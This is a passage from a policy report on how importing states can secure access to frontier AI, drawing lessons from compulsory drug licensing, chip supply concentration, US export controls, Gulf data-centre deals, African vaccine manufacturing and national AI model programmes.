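Suppose a government grants a local technology firm a compulsory licence to AI patents. Natco could make sorafenib under such a licence because it had the chemical formula and its own chemists. The patents licensed to the technology firm would describe methods, such as a way of arranging the calculations inside a model or of speeding up training. Article 29 requires an applicant to describe an invention clearly enough for a skilled person to carry it out, but this does not cover the weights, which are produced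 by running the methods on particular data for months. The firm could lawfully train its own model if it had the means.

A compulsory licence removes the owner's right to sue but doesn't require the owner to do anything. Thailand needed nothing from Merck or Abbott once an Indian factory could supply the drugs. The appeal board in the sorafenib case said that a patent owner should give licensees technical help, but Natco could make the drug without it.

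### Ordering the owner to reveal a secret

The government could try to order the developer to hand over the weights themselves. Article 39 of TRIPS obliges states to protect trade secrets, and a closed model's weights fit its definition well. States must let owners stop others from obtaining or using a secret "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". That covers a firm that knowingly uses stolen weights, so a government could not simply protect such a firm from the owner's claims.

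Article 31 lists conditions for overriding a patent, but Article 39 has no such list for trade secrets. Some lawyers read this as allowing states to compel disclosure, at least for public health and with compensation, because a firm that obeys a court order is not acting dishonestly. Owners can reply that negotiators would have written an exception if they had wanted one. Few countries have tested the point. Gurgula and McDonagh, in *On Compulsory Licensing of Trade Secrets to Safeguard Public Health*, note that British law allows compulsory licences for patents but not for trade secrets. Kilic (2024), in *Into Uncharted Waters*, finds that the protection of trade secrets in AI is legally ambiguous across jurisdictions.

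Even a clear law would be hard to enforce against a foreign developer. The weights are usually on servers in the United States or China, and the developer may have no office, staff or property in the country that wants them. That country's courts could order delivery, but would then have no one in their jurisdiction who could comply. An American court is unlikely to enforce the order, and the American government could forbid the export. Even if the country obtained one model, it would need a new order for each successor.

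Copyright offers little more. It protects what human authors write, and it is unclear whether that includes model weights, which are numbers adjusted by an algorithm. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* argues that copyright and trade secret law fit weights so badly that contracts are the last real protection. That weakness might help someone who already has a copy and never signed a contract, but not a ministry that has no copy. An appendix to the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, lets developing countries license translations and reprints without the owner's consent, but only of published works.

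Lawmakers who discuss compulsory licences in AI mostly mean licences that give AI developers access to copyrighted work, rather than licences that give states access to AI models. In December 2025 an Indian government working paper proposed letting AI developers train on any work they can lawfully access, without the owner's consent, in return for a fixed share of their AI revenue. Plagiarism Today's *Is Compulsory Licensing for AI the Future?* (2025) reports that authors could not opt out. Indian writers and musicians would have to supply AI firms, most of them foreign, and would receive royalties, but India would not gain access to the models.

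### What is within a state's reach

A government has more power over things and people inside its borders. It could take over a data centre built for hosted deployment and get the building, power supply and chips, but the model weights there may be encrypted, as Google's are. Unless the supplier had locked the chips, they could still run open-weight models. But the owner would have a claim for compensation, and suppliers would be reluctant to send more chips.

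A state can also use competition law. Where an authority has found that an owner abused its market power, Article 31 drops both the duty to negotiate first and the home-market rule. In 2003 South Africa's competition authority found that two companies had abused their dominance in HIV drugs, and the companies agreed to license generic makers rather than fight the case. Under TRIPS, a government may issue compulsory licences for patents on chip technology only for public non-commercial use or to correct anti-competitive conduct.

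Competition law can also force a company to disclose secrets. In 2004 the European Commission ordered Microsoft to give rivals the technical information that their server programs needed to work with Windows. Microsoft objected that this would reveal valuable trade secrets, but it lost in court in 2007 and paid more than €1 billion in penalties for complying late. An importing state could bring a similar case to demand API access on fair terms, or the right to move a tuned model's data to another supplier. It would first have to prove that the developer is dominant, which is difficult when several developers compete. The Microsoft order also covered descriptions of how programs communicate but not the source code of Windows, and model weights are closer to source code.

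Article 40 of TRIPS also lets states ban licence terms that abuse intellectual property and harm competition. A government could argue that a developer's ban on using its model's answers to train other models (distillation) is such a term, and refuse to enforce it against local firms. That would make distillation legally safer for those firms at home, though the developer could still close their accounts.

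Conditions on market entry are the most flexible tool. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted 460 to 71 for a resolution that would apply EU copyright law to every generative AI system sold in the EU, wherever it was trained, according to Wolters Kluwer's *From TRIPS to Training Data*. Such rules can change how a company behaves, but the company can also leave the market. A ministry that buys AI services can likewise set terms in its own contracts and refuse any supplier that won't accept them.

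### Whether the threat is enough

Defenders of compulsory licensing say that much of its effect comes without a licence being issued. In 2001, after letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, the American government threatened to override Bayer's patent on the antibiotic ciprofloxacin. Bayer cut its price, and the government dropped the threat. Tenni, Moir and colleagues (2022), in *What is the impact of intellectual property rules on access to medicines?*, reviewed 91 studies, one of which counted 108 attempts to issue compulsory licences in 27 countries since 1995. In a quarter of those attempts, the request alone led to a discount.

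A compulsory licence can also benefit other countries. Thailand issued one for Abbott's HIV drug in January 2007, and by July Abbott had offered lower prices to 40 more countries. One of the studies that Tenni and colleagues reviewed attributes a price cut in Brazil to licensing moves in other countries. These counts may make the method look more effective than it is, because governments tend to threaten when they expect to win. They also leave out threats that governments made in private.

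Owners can also threaten to keep their products off the market. Tenni and colleagues describe a simulation of India's market for a class of diabetes drugs. Licensing all of them would benefit patients by about $1 million a year, but licensing only one would cost patients about $3 million, because it would discourage other firms from launching theirs. The American government puts pressure on countries too. It says it respects the right to issue compulsory licences, but Public Citizen's *Special 301* points out that it has often criticised countries for using that right. In April 2026 the US trade representative's office had India on its Priority Watch List, and Brazil, Thailand, Colombia and the European Union on the list below (USTR, 2026). The lists cover everything from film piracy to counterfeit handbags, so being on them does not prove a dispute over medicines. But PhRMA, the drug industry's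 lobby group, asked for action against licensing threats in Colombia and a new EU licensing system in its *Special 301 Submission 2026* (2026). African countries risk more, because the United States considers their treatment of intellectual property when it reviews their trade preferences.

A threat to issue a compulsory licence for a drug is credible when another firm can make the drug. Brazil had state laboratories and could import from India, and one study in the review concluded that this industrial capability strengthened its position in price talks. No importing state can credibly threaten to make its own copy of Claude or GPT-6. A state can threaten to switch to an open-weight model, which may get it a lower price for ordinary work, but this gives the developer no reason to hand over its weights.

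A country can also threaten to close its market, but the strength of that threat depends on the market's size. The European Union can impose conditions because developers want its customers, and India has enough users to try. A country that provides a tiny share of a developer's revenue has little leverage, because a developer short of chips could sell the same capacity elsewhere. Retaliation would also be harsher than in medicines. When Abbott held back its new drugs, Thai patients still had the generics and everything already on sale, whereas an AI developer could withdraw its old and new models on the same day.

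## Computing power and the concentration of supply

An importing state that loses an AI service can switch to an open-weight model if it has the chips to run one. Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States, and American companies own many of the rest.

### Where the chips are

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, including chips that China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18 per cent. The estimate relies on customs records, which show roughly where advanced AI chips go because nearly all of them pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. According to Sun Media (2026), a Taiwanese news service, the American share of newly added computing power rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026.

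China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips, but many of them are weak. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future with AI, puts China's share at about 11 per cent by electricity use and 5 per cent by computing power. Smuggling makes that share harder to estimate. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of all the computing power in China, but the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

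Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's calculations from company accounts and analysts' reports. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as the cloud company's, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from cloud companies. Two of the leading originators therefore depend on suppliers too.

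Low-income countries have almost no computing power. The World Bank found that they had less than 0.1 per cent of the world's capacity in data centres that rent out space, against 77 per cent in high-income countries. But many rich importing states have little AI computing power either. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that all of Europe's publicly reported major AI data centres together have less AI computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic. It found no large operating cluster of AI chips in Italy, Australia or South Korea.

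### Whose territory, whose company, whose law

A data centre can be in one country, belong to a company from another and use chips from a third. In an Oxford-led study of AI "compute sovereignty", Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu therefore examined the location, ownership and chip supply of data centres separately. They checked the websites of nine cloud companies, three each from the United States, China and Europe, and found 132 hubs with AI chips. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* gives the hubs by location, and The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* by owner.

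| | AI cloud hubs on its territory | AI cloud hubs its companies own |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 87 |
| China | 22 | 39 |
| Europe (EU only for territory) | 27 | 6 |
| Everywhere else | 57 | 0 |

The zero partly reflects the method, since the researchers didn't look at smaller local providers. A count of hubs also doesn't measure their size. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* describes the same method and acknowledges that it shows which chips a place offers but not how many. Even so, the contrast between the columns is large. Brazil had the only hubs in South America and South Africa the only ones in Africa, and foreign companies owned all of them.

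More than one country can have legal control over a data centre. Brazilian law governs an American company's data centre in São Paulo, so Brazil can tax it, inspect it and set rules for the data inside. But under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can order the company to hand over data it holds there. US export rules apply to the chips themselves, whoever owns them, and can forbid the owner to resell them or move them to another country. A Brazilian company that bought its own Nvidia chips would not be subject to the CLOUD Act, but it would still have to follow the export rules.

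Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, find a similar split across the industry. Swiss-based companies supply nine of the 137 AI inputs listed in the report, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four, including chip assembly and testing, though Vietnamese companies supply only one. Liu and Turobov stress that hosting a company's headquarters or factory does not give a government control.

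The concentration of supply doesn't matter much to users while relations with suppliers are good. The World Bank points out that computing power is easy to trade across borders, so a hospital in Accra can rent it in Ireland and notice only a slight delay. Local ownership becomes valuable in a dispute, and companies now sell "sovereign" services to governments that worry about one. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* concludes that the packages from American vendors give customers more control over data and machines, but often change the form of their dependence without reducing it.

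### From the lithography machine to the cloud

Making an advanced chip begins with lithography, in which a machine uses light to print the circuit pattern on a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that use it. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures almost all AI chips, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) calls the supply chain fragile because so much depends on this one firm.

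An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of chips placed beside it so that it can read the model's weights very quickly. Three companies make nearly all of this memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC does most of the packaging that joins the memory to the processor.

Most companies that design the chips own no factories. Nvidia has long dominated chip design, with 70 to 95 per cent of the AI chip market in the estimates that the World Bank cites. Its strongest rivals now include its own customers. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that shipments of the chips Google designs with Broadcom doubled in the third quarter of 2026, to the equivalent of two million H100s. These chips give Google an alternative to Nvidia but do little for a country that wants chips of its own, because most of them go into Google's own data centres. In the last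 stage, cloud companies rent out the finished machines. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about two-thirds of that market.

China shows how hard it is to get round these bottlenecks, even for a producing state with a large electronics industry. Huawei designs AI chips that sell widely at home, but Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If Huawei cannot buy foreign memory, the figure could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028.

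### The memory shortage and the price of a phone

The AI boom's demand for memory has also hurt people who have nothing to do with AI. The same few companies make the memory for data centres and for phones, and they have shifted production to the customers who pay more. Micron has told investors that high-bandwidth memory uses about three times as much wafer as the same amount of ordinary memory.

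The market research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders now take up about half of the world's memory capacity. It forecasts that the average smartphone price will rise about 29 per cent in 2026, while shipments of phones and personal computers will each fall about 14 per cent (Android Authority, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, 2026). The cheapest phones are affected most, because memory makes up more of their cost. IDC expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025.

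Most people in poorer importing states have only a cheap phone as a computer, so the price of an AI answer may fall thirteenfold in a year while the device they need to read it gets more expensive. A health ministry that budgets for an AI service but ignores the phones its nurses will use could find that the phones are the larger obstacle.

### Did the bottlenecks in medicines ease?

Medicines also have a long-standing supply bottleneck in active ingredients, the part of a medicine that treats the disease. Indian firms supply most of Africa's HIV drugs, but India buys about 70 per cent of its imported active ingredients from China, and the share is higher for some antibiotics. When the COVID-19 outbreak closed Chinese factories in early 2020, India restricted exports of 26 ingredients and medicines, including paracetamol, because it feared shortages at home. It lifted most of the restrictions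 about five weeks later.

The shortage ended quickly, but India still depended on Chinese ingredients. In 2020 India offered manufacturers subsidies worth roughly $900 million to make the ingredients at home. A new plant for penicillin G, from which firms make many common antibiotics, opened only in 2024. China still supplied about 70 per cent of India's imported ingredients that year, because its larger factories sell more cheaply and buyers have little reason to pay for a second source until the first one fails.

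The other bottleneck was in materials for COVID-19 vaccines. In early 2021 manufacturers ran short of sterile plastic bags for growing cells, filters, and the fatty particles that carry mRNA. The US government had used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to give its own vaccine suppliers priority. In April the head of the Serum Institute of India publicly asked President Biden to lift what he called an embargo on raw materials. The US released some supplies within ten days, and in June it dropped the priority for three vaccines that Americans were not using.

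Vaccine makers produced about 11 billion COVID-19 doses in 2021, roughly twice the world's output of all vaccines in a normal year. By December the Serum Institute was short of orders rather than materials. Several companies made bags and filters and could add production lines within months, and demand fell once most people who wanted two or three doses had received them.

Chips resemble the vaccine materials in that shortages attract investment. The chip shortage that halted car factories in 2021 turned into a glut of many types of chip by late 2022. The present memory shortage may end the same way once new factories open, but a factory takes two to four years to build, so phone buyers may have to wait until about 2028.

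AI chips are less likely to follow the vaccine pattern, because nobody knows when buyers will have enough. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and customers still want more. Europe 2031 expects growth in the total stock to slow from about 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031 as lithography machines, memory and packaging run short. Even if chips became plentiful, they could still come from the same few companies, just as paracetamol became available again without India gaining a new source.

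### American rules on who may buy chips

Government policy causes some of the concentration. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for selling the most powerful AI chips, and the equipment to make them, to China. Nvidia responded with versions that exchanged data more slowly and so fell outside the rule. A year later the department closed that loophole and extended the licence requirement to more than forty other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, partly to stop chips from reaching China through them.

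In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration divided the world into three tiers for buying advanced chips. The United States and 18 allies could buy freely, and about two dozen countries, including China and Russia, could buy almost none. Everyone else, including India, Brazil, Poland and most of Africa, would face a limit of about 50,000 chips per country from 2025 to 2027. A government could double its limit by signing an agreement with Washington, and small orders did not count towards it. Figures in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) imply that the world had the equivalent of about 44 million H100s in mid-2026, so the limit for each country was roughly a thousandth of the world's total.

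The Trump administration dropped the plan in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, saying it had offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. For the next eighteen months Washington had no general system for sales to the middle group and made separate arrangements with individual countries and companies. The rules on sales to China also changed with the politics. The administration blocked Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, agreed in July to license it, and in December allowed the more powerful H200.

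Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes that a seller of H200s to China must show that the sale will not reduce the supply available to American customers. Gilead's licence for lenacapavir protects Gilead's supply in much the same way. Congress considered going further with the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers first refusal on advanced chips, but left it out of the defence bill that December. China has meanwhile limited its purchases. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

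The rules became stricter again on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, as well as to the countries on the older lists. The stated reason is the risk of diversion to China. There is evidence of diversion through Malaysia. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

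The rule also requires data centres anywhere in the world to have a licence for their advanced chips if they provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Previously, Chinese companies could generally rent such computing power abroad, as Epoch AI noted in April.

For an importing state, the most important part of the rule may be its exemption for companies with American headquarters. They do not need the new licence for the five countries, although the exporter must report the sale. A Brazilian cloud company therefore has to apply for chips that Amazon can install in the same city without applying. The rule lets Brazil host plenty of AI computing power but makes it harder for Brazilians to own any. The 2025 tiers were crude, but a planning ministry could at least use them to work out how many chips its own companies could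 expect.

### The Gulf data-centre deals

The Gulf states have gone furthest in bargaining for chips. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the Emirati company G42 and several American firms announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power, with OpenAI as the first major user. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. G42 would get a fifth, and the rest would go to American companies building there. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company Humain also announced large chip orders.

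American approval lagged behind the announcements. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 advanced chips each for G42 and Humain. G42's maximum was about a third of what it would have received in one year under the reported agreement. There were also political conditions. TechRepublic's *Global Divide* cites a report that an Emirati firm had agreed to avoid Chinese technology in exchange for Nvidia chips.

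The UAE attracts data centres mainly because it builds quickly, though it also has money and gas. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the returns on a data centre in different countries and found that the time needed to connect to power mattered most. A year's delay would cost a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life, which is more than it would lose if its electricity price doubled. The United States and the UAE came top of their ranking because major projects move fastest there. The war with Iran has shown the risk of concentrating so much in one region, and in the same model an eighteen-month delay would push the UAE down to fourth.

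Even this favoured host has little say in the rules. In Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*, Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, asks for trusted partners to help design controls on advanced AI, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

### Power and land in return for access

Leicht, who expects frontier AI to become scarce, wants other importing states to strike a more explicit bargain. A government would offer American cloud companies cheap electricity, or simply a supply of it, and good terms for building data centres, in return for a contractual guarantee of continued access to frontier models. If a company broke its promise, the government could cut the power, leaving the company with an expensive building that earned nothing. If Washington forbade the service, American technology companies with money at stake would lobby against the ban.

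A government can improve on Leicht's offer by promising speed instead of cheap power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a company should be willing to pay at least double American electricity prices to open a year sooner. Quick permits and a grid connection cost the taxpayer much less than a subsidy. In their model, India would rise from fifth place to second if it sped up its projects by a year.

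| Who acts | What it can withdraw | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Host government | Electricity, permits and tax relief | The company still has its models, can serve customers from elsewhere and may be able to ship the chips out |
| AI or cloud company | The model, its updates and technical support | The host keeps the site and the power connection, and can offer them to a rival |
| Producing state's government | Permission to provide the service, chip licences and spare parts | The company loses revenue and may lobby for a reversal |

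The threat to cut the power would probably deter a company from breaking its promise merely to save money. It is weaker than Leicht suggests, though, because chips and other computing equipment account for most of the cost of a data centre, and their owner can move them. While chips are scarce, the owner could quickly put them to use elsewhere. The host could refuse to let them leave, but it would face a claim for compensation and lose future investors.

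The host's bargaining power also changes over time. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon observed that a government gains power over a foreign mining company once the company has dug the mine, because the company can't move it. The host of a data centre gains similar power once the chips arrive. But the chips lose much of their value within about five years, and a company planning to leave can stop replacing them. A guarantee should therefore oblige the company to keep installing new chips and to pay the host if it falls behind.

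A ban by the producing state is the harder case. If Washington forbids an American company to provide its models to a host country, as it briefly did with two of Anthropic's models in 2026, the company has to stop. Its contract will almost certainly excuse it from doing anything its home law prohibits, so the host has no claim for damages. If the host then cuts off the company's power, it punishes a company that wanted to keep serving it and loses the jobs and taxes.

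Industry lobbying may still work. It helped to end the country tiers, and Nvidia's campaign to sell the H20 succeeded in about three months. However, a tax office or a hospital that has built its work around a model cannot wait that long. Lobbying also failed to prevent the rule of November 2026. American cloud companies won an exemption under that rule, and they might do the same in a dispute over access without winning anything for the host.

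Supplying other parts of the chain has not secured access either. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* argues that a country gains leverage by becoming indispensable in one area, such as energy or data. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, yet under American pressure the Netherlands has never let it sell them to China. Axios reports that the European Union joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains, while Washington was still restricting the EU's access to the strongest models.

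China has used a bottleneck more successfully. It has about 90 per cent of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). After it tightened export controls on rare earths in 2025, the United States agreed to a trade truce that eased restrictions on both sides. But China controlled the supply itself and could bear the cost of a trade war, which few importing states could do.

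A host government can still make the bargain worthwhile by asking for rights to use the machines as well as promises of service. In project finance, lenders often have "step-in" rights to take over a project if its operator fails. A government could ask for similar rights over part of a data centre, so that it could run open-weight models there if the service stopped for any reason. Using Epoch AI's rule that a data centre draws about twice the power of its chips, a 100-megawatt site would hold around 70,000 H200s. A tenth of those chips could run more than 400 copies of Kimi K3, at sixteen chips per copy. The models would be months behind the frontier and American suppliers might refuse to maintain the machines, but public services could keep working for some years.

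Few of the poorest states can make any such offer. Iyer cites as an encouraging exception in Africa a geothermal-powered data centre in Kenya, which Microsoft and G42 announced in 2024. They planned to start with 100 megawatts and grow to a gigawatt. Kenya's national demand peaks at about 2.4 gigawatts, so the finished site would need about two-fifths as much power as the rest of the country uses at its peak.

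## Local production: vaccine plants and national AI models

A data centre like the one planned for Kenya puts foreign machines in the country, but many governments want to make the product themselves. African states have been trying to make their own vaccines since India halted vaccine exports in 2021. More recently, states on several continents have begun funding their own AI models.

### Africa's target of 60 per cent

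The African Union wants the continent to make 60 per cent of the vaccines it uses by 2040. Africa needs more than a billion doses a year and makes about 1 per cent of them, according to figures from its disease control agency reported in *South Africa's Biovac aims to dramatically increase vaccine production* (Imray, 2026). Output would have to rise from roughly 10 million doses a year to more than 600 million, even if demand stayed the same.

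African firms make only one vaccine from start to finish, the yellow fever vaccine of the Institut Pasteur in Dakar, Senegal. Most other production on the continent is "fill and finish", in which a plant imports the active substance in bulk, puts it into vials, and labels and packs them.

Aspen Pharmacare, a South African company, did this work for Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine in 2021. Johnson & Johnson decided where the doses went and sent millions to Europe while most Africans were still unvaccinated (Gallgher 2026, *Ensuring regional vaccine production shifts power, not just factories*). In March 2022 Aspen obtained a licence to sell the vaccine across Africa under its own brand. No government or purchasing scheme ordered any, because the shortage had ended by then. Aspen has since agreed to bottle four routine vaccines from the Serum Institute of India.

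Moderna signed an agreement with Kenya in 2022 for a $500 million plant that could make up to 500 million doses of mRNA vaccine a year. In April 2024 it shelved the plan, saying it had received no vaccine orders for Africa since 2022.

BioNTech, the German company that developed an mRNA vaccine with Pfizer, got further. It designed a factory that fits into shipping containers and broke ground in Kigali, Rwanda, in June 2022. DW's *BioNTech builds vaccine factory in Rwanda* reported an original plan for about 50 million doses a year, with production starting 12 to 18 months after the containers arrived. They arrived in March 2023, so production should have started by late 2024. In October 2025 BioNTech was still building the plant, with up to €95 million from the European Union and its investment bank, according to MedPath's *EIB and European Commission Partner with BioNTech*. The company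 had also planned plants in South Africa and Senegal. It dropped the South African one, and *A Potential Blow for Africa’s Hopes of Greater Vaccine Self-reliance* reports that it was discussing a smaller site or a research centre for Senegal.

BioNTech's position has worsened since then. It lost €531.9 million in the first quarter of 2026 and is handing production of its COVID-19 vaccine to Pfizer, Health Policy Watch reports. In September it said it had found no buyer for its plants in Germany and Singapore and would close them. One is in Marburg, where BioNTech coordinated construction of the containers for Kigali, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. The closures do not include Kigali, but the plant there will depend on a company that is cutting its manufacturing elsewhere.

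### Remaking a vaccine without its owner

In June 2021 the World Health Organization and the Medicines Patent Pool chose Afrigen, a small biotechnology company in Cape Town, to develop an mRNA vaccine and teach other firms to make it. Moderna did not share its process, so Afrigen took the composition of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine from public sources and designed its own process. The company had a laboratory batch by early 2022, and the vaccine later worked in mice, rats, hamsters and monkeys.

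Turning the laboratory process into one that a regulator would accept took much longer. South Africa's medicines regulator certified Afrigen's plant in May 2026, almost five years after the programme began. The certificate covers material for early and mid-stage clinical trials (Cullinan 2026, *Failure was Never an Option*), so Afrigen still can't sell vaccines from the plant. Afrigen has also stopped clinical development of its COVID-19 vaccine. The vaccine now serves only as a worked example of a process that can make other vaccines, and researchers linked to the programme are working on candidates for tuberculosis, HIV and pandemic influenza.

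Afrigen's fifteen partner companies are at very different stages. The Medicines Patent Pool counted four completed demonstrations of the technology by October 2026 and expects three more by the end of the year. It warns that a demonstration does not mean a factory is ready to produce. Biovac, another Cape Town company, is working out how to make larger quantities.

The programme has cost little by industry standards. VaccineNation put the programme's funding at $117 million, less than a quarter of what Moderna planned to spend on its Kenyan plant. The programme is seeking another €25 million for 2027 to 2030 to cover coordination and training, but not clinical trials, which are far more expensive.

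Critics doubt that the programme has changed who controls the technology. Matthew Herder and Ximena Benavides, two legal scholars who interviewed 35 people involved, warned in 2024 that the hub might turn out to be a technical fix that leaves existing arrangements in place. Afrigen's experience partly supports them. It has no product and no buyer, but it does have know-how that no foreign owner can withdraw.

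### Paying for doses instead of buildings

Gavi's African Vaccine Manufacturing Accelerator, launched in June 2024, is meant to address the lack of buyers. Donors have pledged nearly $1.2 billion over ten years. A manufacturer receives a lump sum once the WHO has prequalified its vaccine, meaning approved it for purchase by UN agencies, and then a further payment for each dose it sells through UNICEF's tenders. Slides for Gavi's December 2025 board meeting show $250 million set aside for the lump sums and $750 million for the per-dose payments, which range from 30 to 50 cents.

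At those rates, $750 million would support 1.5 to 2.5 billion doses. Over ten years, that is 150 to 250 million doses a year, at most about a quarter of what Africa needs now. The fund could therefore start an industry but could not by itself bring Africa close to 60 per cent.

Gavi's *African Vaccine Manufacturing Accelerator (AVMA)* (2025), a paper for the same meeting, counts 18 manufacturers that have expressed interest, compared with a target of five, and 13 technology transfers under way. Development banks and similar lenders have committed about $3 billion. But Gavi expects only three African manufacturers to reach prequalification within five years, and the first payment has been delayed to late 2026.

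The fund's terms also address the problem that Aspen's exports exposed. A vaccine qualifies if a firm makes it entirely in Africa. If an African plant only fills the vials, the company that holds the WHO's approval must control that plant, according to the terms Gavi (2026) put to its board in July. A foreign company therefore can't qualify just by hiring an African plant to do its bottling.

Some critics say the money comes too late. Semafor's *Africa's vaccine sovereignty goal is set for its biggest hurdle* (2026) summarises Els Torreele and Heather Sherwin's argument that a firm has to pay for research, clinical trials and regulatory paperwork before it can earn anything from the fund. Large international companies can afford this, but most new African ones can't. Gavi has accepted part of the criticism, and in May 2026 it asked its board for $189 million to remove obstacles at earlier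 stages and to buy up to 70 million doses from start-up manufacturers.

### Why some plants have work and others don't

Steady orders matter most. The Institut Pasteur in Dakar has sold its yellow fever vaccine to UN agencies for decades, whereas Aspen had a finished product, a licence and a modern plant but no customers. Moderna said it left Kenya because of a lack of orders. A vaccine plant costs nearly as much to run when idle as when busy, and staff with nothing to make lose their skills or leave.

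New African firms find it harder to win orders because their vaccines cost more. The Serum Institute makes more than a billion doses a year, so it can spread the cost of its laboratories, inspections and staff over far more sales than they can. The five-in-one childhood vaccine now costs around a dollar a dose. Gavi's payment of 30 to 50 cents a dose would close a large part of the price gap, but only while the fund lasts. After that, a health ministry that chose the African vaccine would spend more on each child, and with aid falling it might have to vaccinate fewer children.

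A plant also needs a competent national regulator, because the WHO will not prequalify a vaccine unless it trusts the regulator overseeing the factory. The WHO grades regulators from 1 to 4 and looks for at least level 3. Delese Mimi Darko, who heads the African Medicines Agency, told Semafor, "If your regulator is not strong, your product is a waste." Gavi blames regulatory and technical delays for most of the slippage in its fund.

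The WHO has set up a training hub because it found too few people with experience of making biological medicines. Africa also imports 95 per cent of its pharmaceutical ingredients, according to Gallgher, so a plant in Cape Town or Dakar can still run out of materials if exporters keep them for themselves, as vaccine makers found in 2021.

Biovac, which is partly owned by the South African government, is better placed than most vaccine makers to produce locally. It already bottles or distributes vaccines against polio, tuberculosis and tetanus. It is now testing a cholera vaccine based on technology from the International Vaccine Institute in South Korea, and hopes to make it from start to finish by late 2028. A global shortage of cholera vaccine since about 2022 suggests there will be buyers. The European Investment Bank has lent Biovac €75 million towards a new plant, and the African Development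 Bank $15 million. Imray puts the plant's potential output at about 150 million doses a year, a quarter of the African Union's target. *AfDB provides $15m to Biovac for new multi-vaccine production facility* (Burger, 2026) gives a figure of 500 million for the whole company.

### National AI models

In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model with 70 billion weights that they trained from scratch. They published the weights, the methods and the training data, which includes text in more than a thousand languages. The main training run took about six million chip-hours on a public supercomputer. Apertus is not frontier AI, however. Its training used about 7 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and outside estimates for Grok 4, which the American company xAI had released two months earlier, are about seventy times higher.

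India approved a five-year national AI programme in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.2 billion. It lent the start-up Sarvam 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months, with a subsidy of roughly $12 million. Sarvam presented a model with 105 billion weights in February 2026 and compared it with DeepSeek's R1, then a year old.

South Korea has run its programme as a contest. In August 2025 the government chose five teams, gave them chips and data, and announced that it would drop the weakest about every six months. The target was 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. In the first round, in January 2026, the government dropped the internet company Naver, partly because it had reused a component from Alibaba's Qwen. The rule against such reuse supports the aim of building everything at home, but it helped remove the Korean company with the most obvious way of reaching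 users, since Naver runs the country's main search engine.

The United Arab Emirates has trained models from scratch and adapted existing ones. Its Falcon 180B, trained on up to 4,096 chips, was the largest open-weight model when it came out in September 2023. Two years later, a university and a company in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a much smaller model adapted from Qwen. Its developers reported mathematics scores close to those of far larger models.

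| Model | Released | How its developers made it | An older model of similar ability | Among the best models that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B (UAE) | September 2023 | Trained from scratch | GPT-3.5, November 2022 | GPT-4 |
| Apertus 70B (Switzerland) | September 2025 | Trained from scratch | Llama 3.1 70B, July 2024 | GPT-5 |
| K2 Think (UAE) | September 2025 | Adapted from Qwen 2.5 | Leading models of 2025, in mathematics only | GPT-5 |
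| Sarvam 105B (India) | February 2026 | Trained from scratch | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 |

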